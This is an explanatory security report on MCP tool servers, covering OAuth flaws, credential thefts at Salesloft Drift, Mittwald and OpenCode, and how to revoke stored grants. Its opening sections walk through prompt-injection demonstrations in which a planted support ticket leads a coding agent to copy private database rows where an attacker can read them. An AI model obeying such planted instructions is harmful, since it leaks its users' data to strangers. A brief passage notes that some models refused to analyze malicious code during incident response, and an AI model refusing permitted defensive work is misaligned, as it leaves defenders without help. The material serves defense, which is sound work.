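A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can mistake one for the other. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into material that an agent will read, and the agent then uses its user's access to make tool calls the user never wanted.

The security company General Analysis demonstrated this in 2025 with Supabase, a database service that has an MCP server. In the demonstration, an attacker submitted a support ticket containing instructions for an AI agent. A developer then asked a coding agent to list the latest tickets. The agent read the instructions, retrieved private data from the database and wrote it into the ticket, where the attacker could see it. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes the same sequence. Neither account reports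 that anyone had used the attack against a real customer.

The agent could do this because the credential behind the tools was for a service role that bypassed the database's row-level security, the rules that determine which rows each user can read (Willison, 2025, *6th July 2025*, quoting General Analysis). The agent had access to private data that the person who wrote the ticket did not, and it followed that person's instructions.

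Giving the agent its user's own permissions would reduce the damage without preventing the attack. The security company Cato demonstrated a similar attack on the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes project management and support software. Willison (2025), in *19th June 2025*, summarizes the demonstration, in which an outsider's support ticket led an employee's agent to act with the employee's internal access. Employees who handle support tickets normally need to read both the tickets and some private data, so their ordinary permissions can be enough for the attacker.

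### Why valid tokens don't prevent this

Suppose a stranger plants a ticket instructing Dana's agent to copy a customer's payment history into a public GitHub issue. The MCP server checks that the agent's token is genuine, current and intended for this server. The CRM accepts the server's CRM credential and returns the history, and GitHub accepts the server's GitHub credential and publishes the issue. Each system correctly verifies that the caller may make the request, but the tokens don't show that the instruction came from a stranger's ticket.

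The ban on token passthrough doesn't help here, because the server uses separate upstream tokens, as the specification requires. Shorter token lifetimes also help little, since the agent can make both calls within seconds.

Narrower scopes can limit the harm, and so can per-call authorization, in which the server checks on every tool call whether the caller may perform that operation on that record.

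| Problem | Effect of narrower scopes | Effect of per-call authorization |
|---|---|---|
| A shared account can read every customer's file | Limits what anyone can reach through the account | The server refuses Dana's request for a customer outside her region |
| The server mixes up users or organizations | Little, if all users need the same types of data | Supplies the missing check |
| A ticket contains planted instructions | Removes operations that the job doesn't need | Limits the agent to what Dana may do, but can't detect that the instruction isn't hers |

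If Dana's agent only needs to check the status of bugs, its GitHub access can be read-only, so the planted ticket can't make it publish an issue. The agent may still be able to write to the CRM, because that is part of its job. If the ticket's author can see replies on the ticket, the agent could put the payment history in a reply instead. Scopes work best when they separate access to private data from the ability to send data to outsiders, which isn't always possible for a support agent.

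Per-call authorization has to use an identity that the server has verified. If the agent can name the user in the tool call, an attacker can get the agent to name someone else. Huang and colleagues distinguish servers that check each caller from servers that check only whether they themselves are already signed in to Slack or Amazon. Only the first kind would refuse a stranger's call after a legitimate user had connected the account.

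To guard against planted instructions, the server can add a rule about the operation itself, such as showing Dana the full text of any message leaving the company and requiring her to confirm it. This depends on Dana reading the text, which she is less likely to do if her agent asks her 400 times a day.

### The Fudan-led measurement of remote servers

The most extensive test of OAuth at live MCP servers comes from a team led by researchers at Fudan University. Zhou and colleagues searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected systems, for signs of MCP servers. They then sent each candidate the protocol's opening message and kept those that answered correctly. The sample became much smaller as the researchers narrowed it to servers they could test:

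| Stage | Servers |
|---|---|
| Candidate addresses after removal of duplicates | 28,715 |
| Live remote MCP servers | 7,973 |
| Servers with OAuth | 2,428 |
| Servers that advertised dynamic client registration | 1,118 |
| Servers that the team could test from start to finish | 119 |

A manual review of 100 of the live servers found one that wasn't a real MCP server, so the count of 7,973 is probably close.

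Of those 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without authentication. Most of those the researchers looked at were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal CRM server that let any caller search more than 5,000 records with customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. An attacker doesn't need to confuse a server like this, because it will use its upstream access for any caller.

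#### How the tests worked

The researchers connected to each of the 119 servers with the AI coding assistant in the editor VS Code and recorded the traffic with Burp Suite, a tool for inspecting web requests. Their own add-on first used the return address to separate the two authorizations. An address on the user's machine indicated authorization from the client to the MCP server, and an address at a remote server indicated authorization from the MCP server to the upstream service. The add-on then matched each request with its replies using the `state` values and authorization codes.

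It found some flaws from the recorded traffic alone, such as a missing PKCE challenge. To find others, it sent altered requests, such as ones with a different return address or a code that the client had already used. The researchers tested consent pages by opening links in a browser and looking at what appeared. They used their own accounts and stopped before any step that would have taken over a real user's account.

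The add-on raised 379 alerts. The team checked each by hand, confirming 325 as flaws and rejecting 54 as false. Each of the 119 servers had at least one flaw.

| Flaw | Servers affected, of 119 |
|---|---|
| Lets an anonymous client register any return address | 114 |
| Accepts authorization requests without proper PKCE | 81 |
| Doesn't show the user the return address | 72 |
| Doesn't match the return address strictly | 28 |
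| Accepts a client ID that it never registered | 12 |
| Requires PKCE from the MCP client but omits it upstream | 12 |
| Puts the return address in an unprotected `state` value | 7 |
| Accepts an authorization code more than once | 6 |
| Uses missing or predictable `state` values | 3 |

These counts add up to 335, ten more than the total in the paper, which doesn't explain the difference.

#### The two delegated-authorization flaws

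Two of the nine flaws arise in delegated authorization, which is the MCP server's own authorization with an upstream service. Of the 119 servers, 81 used it. The two flaws affected 18 servers between them, including one that had both.

Twelve servers required PKCE from the MCP client but didn't use it in their own requests to the upstream service. A thief who intercepts an authorization code from the upstream service usually can't exchange it directly, because the exchange also requires the MCP server's client secret. But the thief might be able to insert the stolen code into their own authorization at the MCP server. The server would then store the victim's upstream tokens under the thief's identity and use them for the thief's requests.

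Of the 81 servers with delegated authorization, 40 put the MCP client's return address in the `state` value that they sent upstream. Apparently 33 of them protected or checked it, but the other seven didn't check it for changes afterwards. An attacker could replace the address with their own and send the altered link to a victim. After the victim approved access, the server would send its authorization code to the attacker. Obsidian found this design at one company, which it doesn't name. Zhou and colleagues recommend sending only a random value in `state` and keeping the return address in the server's own records.

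#### Limits of the sample

The 119 servers don't represent remote MCP servers in general. The team tested only servers with dynamic registration, because setting up clients by hand on the others would have taken too long. From the 1,118 that advertised it, they removed 387 duplicates, 32 that needed no authorization and 7 that returned a code without involving the user. They couldn't test another 573, including 316 behind strict company access controls. Those may well be better protected than the 119. The search engines also miss servers on private networks and behind some firewalls.

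The finding that every server had a flaw depends heavily on one definition. The study counts a server as flawed if it lets a new client register any return address. This helps an attacker, but the Model Context Protocol's security rules of 28 July 2026 require only that return addresses use HTTPS or point to the user's own machine, and an attacker's website can use HTTPS. A server could follow that rule, show a clear consent page and still be among the 114.

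The study also doesn't count how many servers were open to consent reuse. The closest figure is the 72 that didn't show users the return address, but some of those might still have asked for consent. The results are stronger evidence that developers often omit individual protections than that one click would compromise most of these servers. Some of the flaws were serious, though. The team's reports to vendors led to nine entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, seven of them for unrestricted return addresses.

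### Wrongly obtained access after the agent is revoked

Suppose Dana's employer notices strange activity in the CRM and disables her agent. If the cause was consent reuse, the attacker's client has its own ID and token at the proxy. Disabling Dana's agent affects neither, so the proxy keeps accepting the attacker's calls and renewing Dana's CRM token to serve them.

Dana can withdraw `mcp-proxy`'s access at the CRM, which cuts off both the attacker and all her legitimate clients. But the attacker's token for the proxy may still be valid. If the proxy keeps one CRM grant per user, the attacker could regain access as soon as Dana reconnects her agent. The proxy's operator also has to cancel the attacker's tokens and registration.

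Square's first fix restricted the return addresses that clients could register, but only for new clients. Clients registered before the fix still worked, so an attacker who already had one could continue the attack. Asana, by contrast, reset every connection to its MCP server, according to SANS's *NewsBites* (2025). All its users had to reconnect, but Asana didn't have to work out which connections were safe.

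After an account-linking swap, the server stores Bob's GitHub tokens under Alice's identity. Bob could disable all his agents without affecting her access, and a list of his connections at the server might not include those tokens. He can revoke the server's access at GitHub, but the entry there has the server's usual name, so he has little reason to suspect it. Disabling Alice's agent doesn't revoke the tokens either, and any other agent she connects to the server can use them.

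Planted instructions can work without anyone granting access improperly. Dana had approved the access her agent used. Disabling the agent leaves the ticket in the database, and the next agent that reads it with the same access may follow the same instructions.

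## What have thefts from integration providers shown?

In a confused deputy attack, the upstream credentials stay on the tool server, but attackers can also copy the credentials and use them directly. In 2025 and 2026, attackers broke into three companies that held credentials for their customers. Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including the website chatbot Drift. Mittwald is a German web host that offered its customers an MCP server. OpenCode makes an AI coding agent and runs Console, a web service that stores its users' keys for AI models.

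| | Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Mittwald, 2026 | OpenCode Console, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider held | OAuth access and refresh tokens for customers' Salesforce, Google and other accounts | Session tokens for customers' hosting accounts | API keys for AI providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic |
| How the attacker got in | Salesloft's GitHub account, then Drift's cloud environment | A flaw in the MCP server | An old system that OpenCode was shutting down |
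| What the credentials opened | Salesforce data at up to several hundred organizations, and a few email accounts | 56 customer projects | Paid accounts with AI providers |
| Who revoked them | Salesloft and Salesforce together; Google for the email tokens | Mittwald | Each user; Anthropic and Google also blocked some keys |
| Time from first known misuse to revocation | 12 days for Salesforce, 19 for email | Between 8 and 13 days | Different for each key |
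| What customers still had to do | Replace credentials for other integrations and any in the stolen data | Look for keys and users the attacker had added; replace credentials stored in their projects | Revoke and replace each key; check for charges |

### Salesloft Drift

Drift powers an AI chatbot that many companies have on their websites, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). A company could connect Drift to its Salesforce account through OAuth, and Salesloft then stored the tokens in its own cloud. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that most customers probably saw Drift as another approved app in Salesforce. But anyone who broke into Salesloft's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment could also reach those customers' Salesforce data.

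The first reports, in August 2025, didn't explain how the attacker had obtained the tokens. Salesloft did so in September, after an investigation by Google's security firm Mandiant. According to the company's statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attacker had access to its GitHub account between March and June. The attacker downloaded material from several code repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are automated jobs that GitHub runs, and also explored the Salesloft and Drift systems during those months. The attacker then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens.

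Salesloft did not explain how the attacker got into the GitHub account, as Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* notes, or how the attacker got from there into AWS. CyberScoop adds that the company didn't explain why the tokens were in the AWS environment. SpecterOps argues that Salesloft kept deployment secrets in GitHub, so control of GitHub led to control of AWS. That is plausible, because companies often give GitHub workflows the cloud keys needed to install new software, but Salesloft's statement doesn't include this step.

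#### What the attacker did with the tokens

In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's threat intelligence group (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the next stage, the thefts from Salesforce, from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a customer's Salesforce system, then exported large amounts of data. One query was for up to 10,000 support cases. A program the attacker used connected to Salesforce under the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", which suggests that it was written to go through many organizations in turn.

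The attacker then searched the exported data for AWS keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues believe the campaign's main purpose was to collect such credentials. Support cases can contain them because people sometimes paste a key into a ticket when they describe a problem. A stolen Drift token could therefore lead to credentials for systems unconnected to Drift, and revoking the token would not disable those credentials.

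The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organizations. The attacker may have exported data from fewer of them.

#### The revocations

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for the Drift application. Salesforce also removed Drift from AppExchange, its app store. The tokens were revoked 12 days after the first known theft and two days after the last theft for which Google gives a date, so the attacker may already have finished.

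In an alert that day, Salesloft said it had "proactively revoked connections between Drift and Salesforce", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App*, and asked customers to reconnect the two products. KrebsOnSecurity describes reconnecting as the step that would invalidate the old tokens, but according to Google, Salesloft and Salesforce had already revoked them all. KrebsOnSecurity also notes that the alert gave no sign that anyone had stolen the tokens. A customer could have followed the instructions without realizing that it should check its data for exposed passwords. Google published its warning six days later.

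Salesloft at first indicated that the campaign affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift Email, which connects to Google Workspace, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google revoked those tokens, disabled the integration, and advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

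Customers still had a lot to do after both revocations. Larsen and colleagues told them to:

- list every service they had connected to Drift, then revoke and replace the credentials for each one;
- search their Salesforce data for keys and passwords, and replace any they found;
- check Salesforce's logs for activity by the user account that Drift connected through;
- ask Salesforce for a copy of the attacker's queries.

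The logs were still useful because the attacker had deleted the query jobs but not the logs themselves.

### Mittwald

Mittwald hosts websites, mainly for web agencies. Its customers manage their sites through a control panel called mStudio, and its MCP server let their AI assistants do the same. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) summarizes the company's incident report and its answers to customers' questions. An attacker read the session tokens of customers who had used the server. A service issues a session token after someone signs in, to keep them signed in. Mittwald had already checked the password and any second factor before issuing the token, so a thief with the token needed neither.

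Each token gave its holder the customer's full rights in mStudio for every project the customer could access. An agency may have access to many clients' websites, so the count of 56 compromised projects doesn't show how many tokens the attacker used.

Managing director Robert Meyer published a timeline on 7 November 2026, which David and KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) both relay:

| Date | Event |
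|---|---|
| 21 October | The attacker first tests the flaw in the MCP server |
| From 23 October | The attacker opens test accounts, behaves like an ordinary customer and tries simple injection attacks |
| 27 October | The attacker opens another account and exploits the flaw five minutes later |
| 4 November | Mittwald notices unusual behavior, locks the attacker's first account and switches off the MCP server |
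| 5 November | Mittwald blocks projects with traces of the attack and disables mStudio sign-ins and SSH access |
| 6 November | Mittwald finishes examining the 56 projects and the MCP server, and finds no others affected |
| 7 November | mStudio and SSH are available again |

SSH is a way to control a server remotely by typing commands.

Switching off the MCP server on 4 November stopped the attacker from reading more tokens there. That alone wouldn't have cancelled any token the attacker had already copied, because mStudio would still have accepted it. Mittwald also revoked all the tokens and blocked customers' API keys as a precaution. The timeline doesn't date these steps, but they had happened by 9 November, when David reported them.

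The flaw is still largely unexplained. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reports that it is unclear whether the mistake was in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source MCP libraries. If it was in a library, other companies' servers could have the same flaw. Mittwald promised a detailed account for the following week, but KIberblick was still waiting for it on 13 November.

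The server's documentation suggests how it may have stored tokens. A copy on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, describes a separate program that handles OAuth and shares a session store with the MCP server. A store like this keeps many customers' sessions in one place. The documentation doesn't show that Mittwald's live server used this setup or that the attacker read the tokens from this store.

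#### What customers had to check

Mittwald told anyone who had used the MCP server after 27 October to assume the attacker had compromised their account. These users had to change their mStudio password and turn on two-factor authentication, although the attacker hadn't taken any passwords. They also had to check the API keys, project tokens and SSH keys in all their projects and delete any they didn't recognize.

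That check matters because someone signed in to mStudio as a customer may be able to create new ways in. If an attacker used a stolen session token to add an SSH user to an agency's project, revoking the token would end the attacker's access to mStudio but leave the SSH user in place. KIberblick reports that customers were advised to look especially for SSH users they hadn't set up themselves, but it doesn't report that anyone found one.

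Customers also had to replace the credentials stored in their projects, such as those for databases, email accounts and outside services. Mittwald couldn't replace all of these for them, because some came from other companies. Agencies had to inform everyone else who used the projects, and Mittwald gave them text to send to their clients.

The 27 October cut-off would make sense if the server no longer stored the tokens of customers who had stopped using it before then, or if those tokens had expired. If so, customers who disconnected their assistants in time were protected because the server no longer held valid tokens for them.

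Mittwald suffered another attack in the night before 12 November, this time through a flaw in its company website. The company shut down mStudio and SSH again and restored them the next day. It told the German news site heise that it had found no sign of access to internal systems. On 13 November, the MCP server was still offline, and Mittwald was directing customers to its command-line tool.

### OpenCode Console

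OpenCode Console lets a team share access to AI models. An administrator saves the team's API keys in a workspace, and Console uses them to send requests to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* explains that team members never see the keys. Console is therefore a gateway to the AI providers, and the keys are its upstream credentials.

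On 17 October 2026, OpenCode confirmed that someone had broken in the night before. Its email to affected users described unauthorized access to "a legacy system that we were in the process of decommissioning", which may have exposed the keys saved in their workspaces. The old system might therefore have still held working keys even if the new one was secure. Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées* reports that OpenCode didn't disclose how the attackers got in or how long they stayed.

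OpenCode said 1.4% of Console users were affected, all of whom had connected outside providers. It did not say how many accounts were affected or how many keys were exposed. The percentage can't be turned into a count either, because the founder's July claim of about 13 million monthly users was for the coding agent, not Console.

A thief who steals a model API key can spend the owner's money. Clubic relays reports from one user who found charges of almost $450 at OpenAI and Anthropic, another who found more than $700 at OpenAI, and a third who reported $1,700. These are the users' own claims, but they fit the providers' responses. OpenAI said it had worked with OpenCode to return credits the attackers had used, and OpenCode said it was reimbursing unauthorized charges.

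OpenCode called the incident a large-scale distillation attack. Distillation trains one AI model on another's answers and takes a very large number of requests, so stolen keys would be useful for it. According to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, the company didn't explain how the attack worked, and some experts doubted the description. Nobody has shown publicly that the attackers used the stolen keys for distillation.

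#### Why users had to replace the keys themselves

OpenCode told affected users to revoke their keys at each provider and create new ones. Deleting a key from Console wasn't enough, because the provider would still accept any copy the thief had.

Anthropic revoked the keys it believed the attackers had, and Google also blocked keys. But users couldn't safely assume that a provider had found all of their keys, and the security firm Safeguard advised them not to treat a key as safe just because its usage looked normal. Safeguard's list of steps, which Infosecurity Magazine reproduces, covered every key ever stored in the workspace, including keys that other administrators had added.

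Replacing a key also takes more work than revoking it. A team may have used the same OpenAI key in Console, its automated software tests and a product its customers rely on, and all three stop working when the team revokes the key. Safeguard recommended creating the new key before revoking the old one. A team that also updates every system before revoking the old key avoids an outage, but the thief can keep using that key in the meantime. Some teams may have preferred an outage because charges were already reaching hundreds of dollars.

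### Why some tokens could be revoked in bulk

Salesforce could cut off the Drift tokens without waiting for hundreds of customers to act, while OpenCode's users had to deal with their keys one at a time. The difference comes mainly from what the issuer records about each credential.

When an authorization server issues an OAuth token, it records which application the token is for. Suppose attackers steal 10,000 tokens from a vendor that connects customers to Dana's CRM, and one of the tokens is for her account. The CRM vendor can revoke them all as follows:

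1. It finds the connector's client ID in its records.
2. It cancels every access token and refresh token that it issued to that ID. It doesn't need to know which ones the attackers copied.
3. The attackers can't renew their tokens. Their requests fail at once or when the access tokens expire, depending on how the CRM checks tokens.
4. The connector's own requests fail too, so each customer has to approve access again.

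The last step is safe only after the connector's vendor has removed the attackers from its systems. Otherwise the attackers can copy the new tokens from the same store. On the day it announced the security issue, Salesloft asked its customers to reconnect Drift. Mandiant found in September that the incident was contained. According to SecurityWeek, the integration between Salesforce and Salesloft was restored on 7 September, 18 days after the revocation.

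An API key usually has no such record. OpenAI can identify the customer who created a key, but it normally can't tell that the customer also saved a copy in Console, so it can't search for "all keys stored at OpenCode". A provider can still block stolen keys if it identifies them another way, such as from a list supplied by the company that lost them or from a sudden change in how someone uses a key. OpenCode notified Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so it could have supplied such a list, but the published accounts don't describe how Anthropic and Google chose the keys they blocked.

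A list of exposed keys may be incomplete. The company that lost the keys has to work out which ones the attackers could reach, and it may be wrong, as Salesloft was in its early statement about which Drift customers were affected. Revoking by client ID avoids this problem at one upstream service because it covers every token issued to the application.

Salesforce could cancel only the tokens it had issued. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens it had issued eight days later, and customers had to revoke the credentials for their other integrations themselves. A connector with 20 upstream services would need separate revocations by up to 20 companies, some of which might accept only API keys.

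Mittwald was in the simplest position because it ran both the MCP server and the service behind it. It had issued the stolen tokens and could cancel them without asking another company. If an outside vendor had run the MCP server, Mittwald would first have had to learn about the theft from that vendor or notice it in mStudio.

Bulk revocation also depends on somebody noticing the theft. The attackers had the Salesforce tokens for about 12 days and Mittwald's tokens for at least eight days. The Drift thefts may have ended before anyone revoked a token. Being able to revoke tokens quickly would have helped those customers little unless someone had also detected the misuse sooner.

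### How far AI agents were involved

All three companies sold or supported AI products, but no account of the incidents describes an attacker taking over a customer's agent.

The tokens stolen in the Salesloft case belonged to the integration behind Drift, an AI chatbot. The attacker took them from Drift's cloud environment and used them to query Salesforce directly, so the chatbot had no part in the theft. An ordinary calendar or email product that stored OAuth tokens in the same way could have been robbed too. The case is evidence about the SaaS connector setup that many agents now use, not about how agents behave.

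Mittwald's case is closer, because the flaw was in a server that the company built so customers could connect AI assistants. However, the attacker exploited it from their own account. Mittwald believes the attacker used AI tools, because some steps in the logs are only seconds apart when a person would need much longer. Martin notes that the company gave no other evidence, and that ordinary scripts also work faster than people.

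The attackers broke into the OpenCode web service that stored keys. OpenCode's main product, an AI agent that runs on users' machines, was unaffected. Co-founder Dax Raad said that attackers kept trying to get into OpenCode's systems for 48 hours and that the team used agents to help stop them, but some models refused to analyze malicious code. OpenCode later gained access to an OpenAI program that offers verified users models that refuse such requests less often.

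Once the attackers had the credentials, a customer couldn't have stopped them by disabling an agent. If a company had removed the Drift chatbot from its website on 10 August, the Drift token would have stayed valid at Salesforce unless the company also revoked the grant. Disabling an agent could have helped only before the theft, and only if the provider then deleted the credentials it held for that agent or revoked them at the upstream service.

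## How are stored upstream credentials found and revoked?

Dana's employer has disabled her support agent, but the MCP server still holds grants for her GitHub and CRM accounts. A security team can end that access in eight steps:

1. List the tool servers the agent could reach. The team looks in the agent's settings, the records of any gateway, and the authorization server's log of tokens it issued to the agent. It finds the company's MCP server, and perhaps a local server on Dana's laptop with an API key in its configuration file.
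2. List the upstream grants behind each server, using both the server's own records and each upstream service's list of connected applications. The team finds one GitHub grant and one CRM grant in Dana's name.
3. Block the agent at the server. The team cancels its agent-side tokens and any static key it uses.
4. Stop the work that the server has already accepted. The server's operator ends the job that is updating customer records, the nightly copy of issue statuses, and the automatic renewal of Dana's tokens.
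5. Revoke each grant at its issuer, which means GitHub for one and the CRM vendor for the other. The API key on the laptop needs the same treatment at the service that issued it.
6. Delete the tokens from the server's storage. The team keeps one protected copy of each for the next step.
7. Test that the old tokens fail at GitHub and the CRM, then destroy the test copies.
8. Read the upstream services' logs for any use of the tokens after the cut-off.

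If the operator stopped the job before blocking the agent, the agent could submit another one. If GitHub cancelled the grant while the job was running, the job would fail partway, and the team might not know which customers' records it had changed.

Some emergencies require a different order. When an agent is doing damage, the team should immediately block it at the servers already known to the team and finish the list afterwards. If stopping a task requires the agent's client to send a cancel request, step 4 comes before step 3. If someone may have copied a token, revocation comes first, because steps 3 and 4 don't stop a thief who calls GitHub directly.

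### Finding the grants

The team needs both lists in step 2 because each leaves something out.

| List | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The tool server's records | The tokens it stores, the user each belongs to, and perhaps which agents used them | Grants whose tokens the server has deleted; tokens it filed under the wrong user |
| The upstream service's connected applications | The applications that have access to an account, often with their scopes | The agents behind each application; API keys, which have no application attached |

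Suppose Dana's MCP server can also fetch contracts from Google Drive. Administrators can use a Google API to list the applications a user has authorized. According to Google's *REST Resource*, each entry includes the application's client ID, display name and scopes. The team can compare the client ID with the one in the MCP server's settings, which is more reliable than searching by display name.

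A list of Dana's own grants may still miss an application that an administrator has given access to everyone's data. Google's *How authorized access works* distinguishes these company-wide grants from the ones that individual users approve, so the team should check for both. Google's guide to monitoring grants explains that if nobody knows the application's name, administrators can search for events where users granted a particular scope. A search for Drive access around the date Dana set up her agent would probably find it.

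The server's records often lack an expiry date for refresh tokens because a standard OAuth response has a field for the access token's lifetime but none for the refresh token's. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a draft for the IETF, proposes fields for when the refresh token and the user's authorization expire. Until services adopt such fields, the team should assume that an old refresh token still works.

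Many organizations apparently have no up-to-date list of grants. Material Security, which sells software for monitoring them, published survey results in a contributed article in The Hacker News. In the survey, 80% of security leaders called unmanaged OAuth grants a critical or significant risk, but 45% of organizations did nothing to monitor grants at scale. Another 33% relied on manual work, such as spreadsheets and occasional reviews. The remaining 22% might have had some automated monitoring. The article doesn't give the number of respondents or explain how they were chosen, and the results support the case for the company's product, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

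Reviewing and removing grants by hand can take considerable work. Nudge Security's *OAuth grants* (2023) reports an average of 10 grants per Google Workspace user, each of which takes several clicks to remove in Google's administrator pages. At that rate, a company with 40 employees has about 400 grants to review. Nudge Security sells software for this job.

### What a revocation request does

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard way for an application to cancel its own OAuth tokens. It describes this as a way to clean up when a user logs out or uninstalls the application, since a valid grant could otherwise remain without the user's knowledge.

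Suppose the CRM vendor supports the standard. The MCP server cancels Dana's refresh token as follows:

1. The server sends the CRM's revocation address the refresh token, along with its client ID and secret. It can add a hint about which type of token it is sending.
2. The CRM's authorization server checks the client secret.
3. It checks that it issued the token to this application. If not, it refuses the request.
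4. It invalidates the token and replies with the status code 200.

Only the application that received a token can revoke it this way. An application that can't store a secret securely, such as one on a user's phone, sends only its client ID.

What else the request cancels depends on the type of token and on the authorization server's policy:

| Token in the request | Must the authorization server support revoking it? | Effect on other tokens from the same grant |
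|---|---|---|
| Refresh token | Yes | It should also invalidate the access tokens, if it supports revoking them |
| Access token | No, but it should | It may also revoke the refresh token |

Whether the MCP server asks to revoke an access token or a refresh token, the authorization server may also cancel the underlying grant, but the standard doesn't require this. The MCP server should therefore send the refresh token. If it sends only the access token, the CRM could cancel just that token, and the MCP server could immediately use the refresh token to get another.

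Revoking the refresh token may not end access immediately. If the CRM validates access tokens locally, Dana's current access token still works until it expires. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest either using short-lived access tokens or setting up a private arrangement between the CRM and the token issuer to cancel tokens faster.

Services apply the standard differently. According to MyFitnessPal's *Revoking Tokens*, the service cancels the access and refresh tokens together, whichever one the application sends, though the old tokens may work briefly while the change spreads through its systems. Resend's *Revoke Token* describes an email delivery service that revokes only refresh tokens and returns an error if the request is marked as being for an access token.

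#### What the reply means

A status code of 200 doesn't prove that the request revoked a working token, because the standard also requires the server to return 200 when the token was already invalid. Lodderstedt and colleagues reason that the application couldn't do anything useful with an error, and that an already invalid token needs no revoking.

A 200 response can mislead an operator if the CRM replaces refresh tokens each time the server uses one. If an automatic renewal runs just before the revocation request, the CRM issues a new refresh token and invalidates the old one. If the server then tries to revoke the old token, it receives a 200 and records a success, although the new token may still be valid. Stopping automatic renewals in step 4 prevents this.

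A revocation endpoint can also report success without revoking the token. *Improves conformance to RFC 7009*, Pfeiffer's proposed correction to code hosted by the Drupal website-software project, describes one that did this with access tokens and didn't check the application's credentials.

A 503 reply means the service is unavailable, so the MCP server has to assume that the token still exists. It can retry after a delay.

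#### When the security team doesn't have the client secret

A security team often can't make a revocation request itself. If a vendor runs the connector, the vendor has both the tokens and the client secret. Even if the team finds a copy of Dana's CRM token in a log file, the CRM will refuse a revocation request that doesn't come from the application it issued the token to.

The team then needs the upstream service's administrator controls. Google's, for example, require neither the token nor the client secret. Google's *Method*, last updated in March 2025, describes a command that takes a user's email address and an application's client ID and deletes all the access tokens that the user issued to that application. Dana's other applications keep their access. The description mentions only access tokens, so the team should also test that the refresh token has stopped working.

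If a service has no such control for administrators, Dana may have to revoke the application from her own account settings. According to an early IETF draft of RFC 7009, users need a page like this, where they can see and cancel all their grants, and it is the only way to limit abuse when someone has lost the device that stores a token.

### Why deletion comes after revocation

An RFC 7009 revocation request has to include the token itself. If the MCP server deletes Dana's refresh token first, it can no longer send the request. The grant stays valid, and somebody has to find it in the CRM's own list. The operator should also keep the client secret until the revocations are finished, because the server needs it for every request.

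In *Implementing End-User OAuth Identity Passthrough for Remote MCP Servers*, an article on the blog of the integration software vendor Truto, Gajavalli recommends the right general sequence. When a user disconnects an account, the server should revoke the tokens at the provider, cancel future renewals, delete the stored tokens and mark the account as disconnected.

His sample code has a serious weakness, though, because it deletes the tokens even if revocation fails. If the request doesn't get through, the program logs a warning and continues. If the CRM replies with a 503, the program doesn't even log the warning, because the JavaScript function it uses raises an error only when it gets no reply.

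The article's emergency "kill switch", which is meant to cancel every token for a customer after a security incident, uses the same code. It counts failed accounts, but the count doesn't include failed revocations. During a CRM outage, an operator could therefore see 40 successes and no failures when all 40 grants were still valid, and the program would already have deleted the tokens needed to try again.

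In a safer design, the server marks the token as awaiting revocation and stops using it for anything else. It repeats the revocation request until it gets a clear answer, and only then deletes the token. If it can't get a clear answer, it alerts a person.

For services without a revocation endpoint, Gajavalli says the best a server can do is delete the tokens and cancel the scheduled renewals, since the access token will expire by itself. This stops the server from renewing access with its own copy of the refresh token, but another copy could still produce new access tokens. The operator should therefore also ask Dana or an administrator to remove the application at the service.

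### How Google and Microsoft end access

Administrators often try to end access indirectly, by changing a password or suspending an account. Whether this works depends on the upstream service, and services change their rules over time.

The Google entries in the table below come from two Google pages, *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* (March 2026 version) and *Identify and secure compromised accounts* (June 2026 version). The expiry figures come from Google's OAuth guide for developers (August 2026 version). Most of the Microsoft entries come from Microsoft's emergency guide for Entra ID, its identity system, in a version from about 2024.

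| Event | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody does anything | Refresh tokens usually expire after 7 days if the application is still in testing; others can last much longer | Access tokens last one hour by default, and the application can renew them while the user is still authorized |
| The user's password changes | Cancels access and refresh tokens that include mail access, with some exceptions | Administrators revoke refresh tokens with a separate command |
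| An administrator suspends the user | Resets OAuth tokens, according to Google; some vendors disagree | Applications can't get new tokens, but existing access tokens work until they expire |
| An administrator revokes access directly | Can remove one application's tokens for one user | "Revoke sessions" cancels the user's refresh tokens for every application |

#### Google

When a user changes their password, Google automatically revokes only tokens with mail access, so changing Dana's password wouldn't disconnect an MCP server that can read only her Drive files. The rule exempts scripts written in Apps Script, Google's tool for automating its own products, even if they have mail access. It also doesn't affect app passwords, the separate passwords a user creates for individual programs. In its checklist for departing employees, Google therefore tells administrators to review the remaining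 applications and revoke their access separately.

In late 2015, Google announced a broader version of the rule that covered more types of access. It then dropped that version for business customers and limited the new one to Gmail, according to its *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (2016).

Refresh tokens also expire after six months without use, according to Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), which summarizes Google's documentation. A nightly job would prevent this by using the token every day. Google allows up to 100 refresh tokens per user per application and cancels the oldest when an application exceeds the limit. If Dana has reconnected her server several times, what looks like one connection may have several working tokens.

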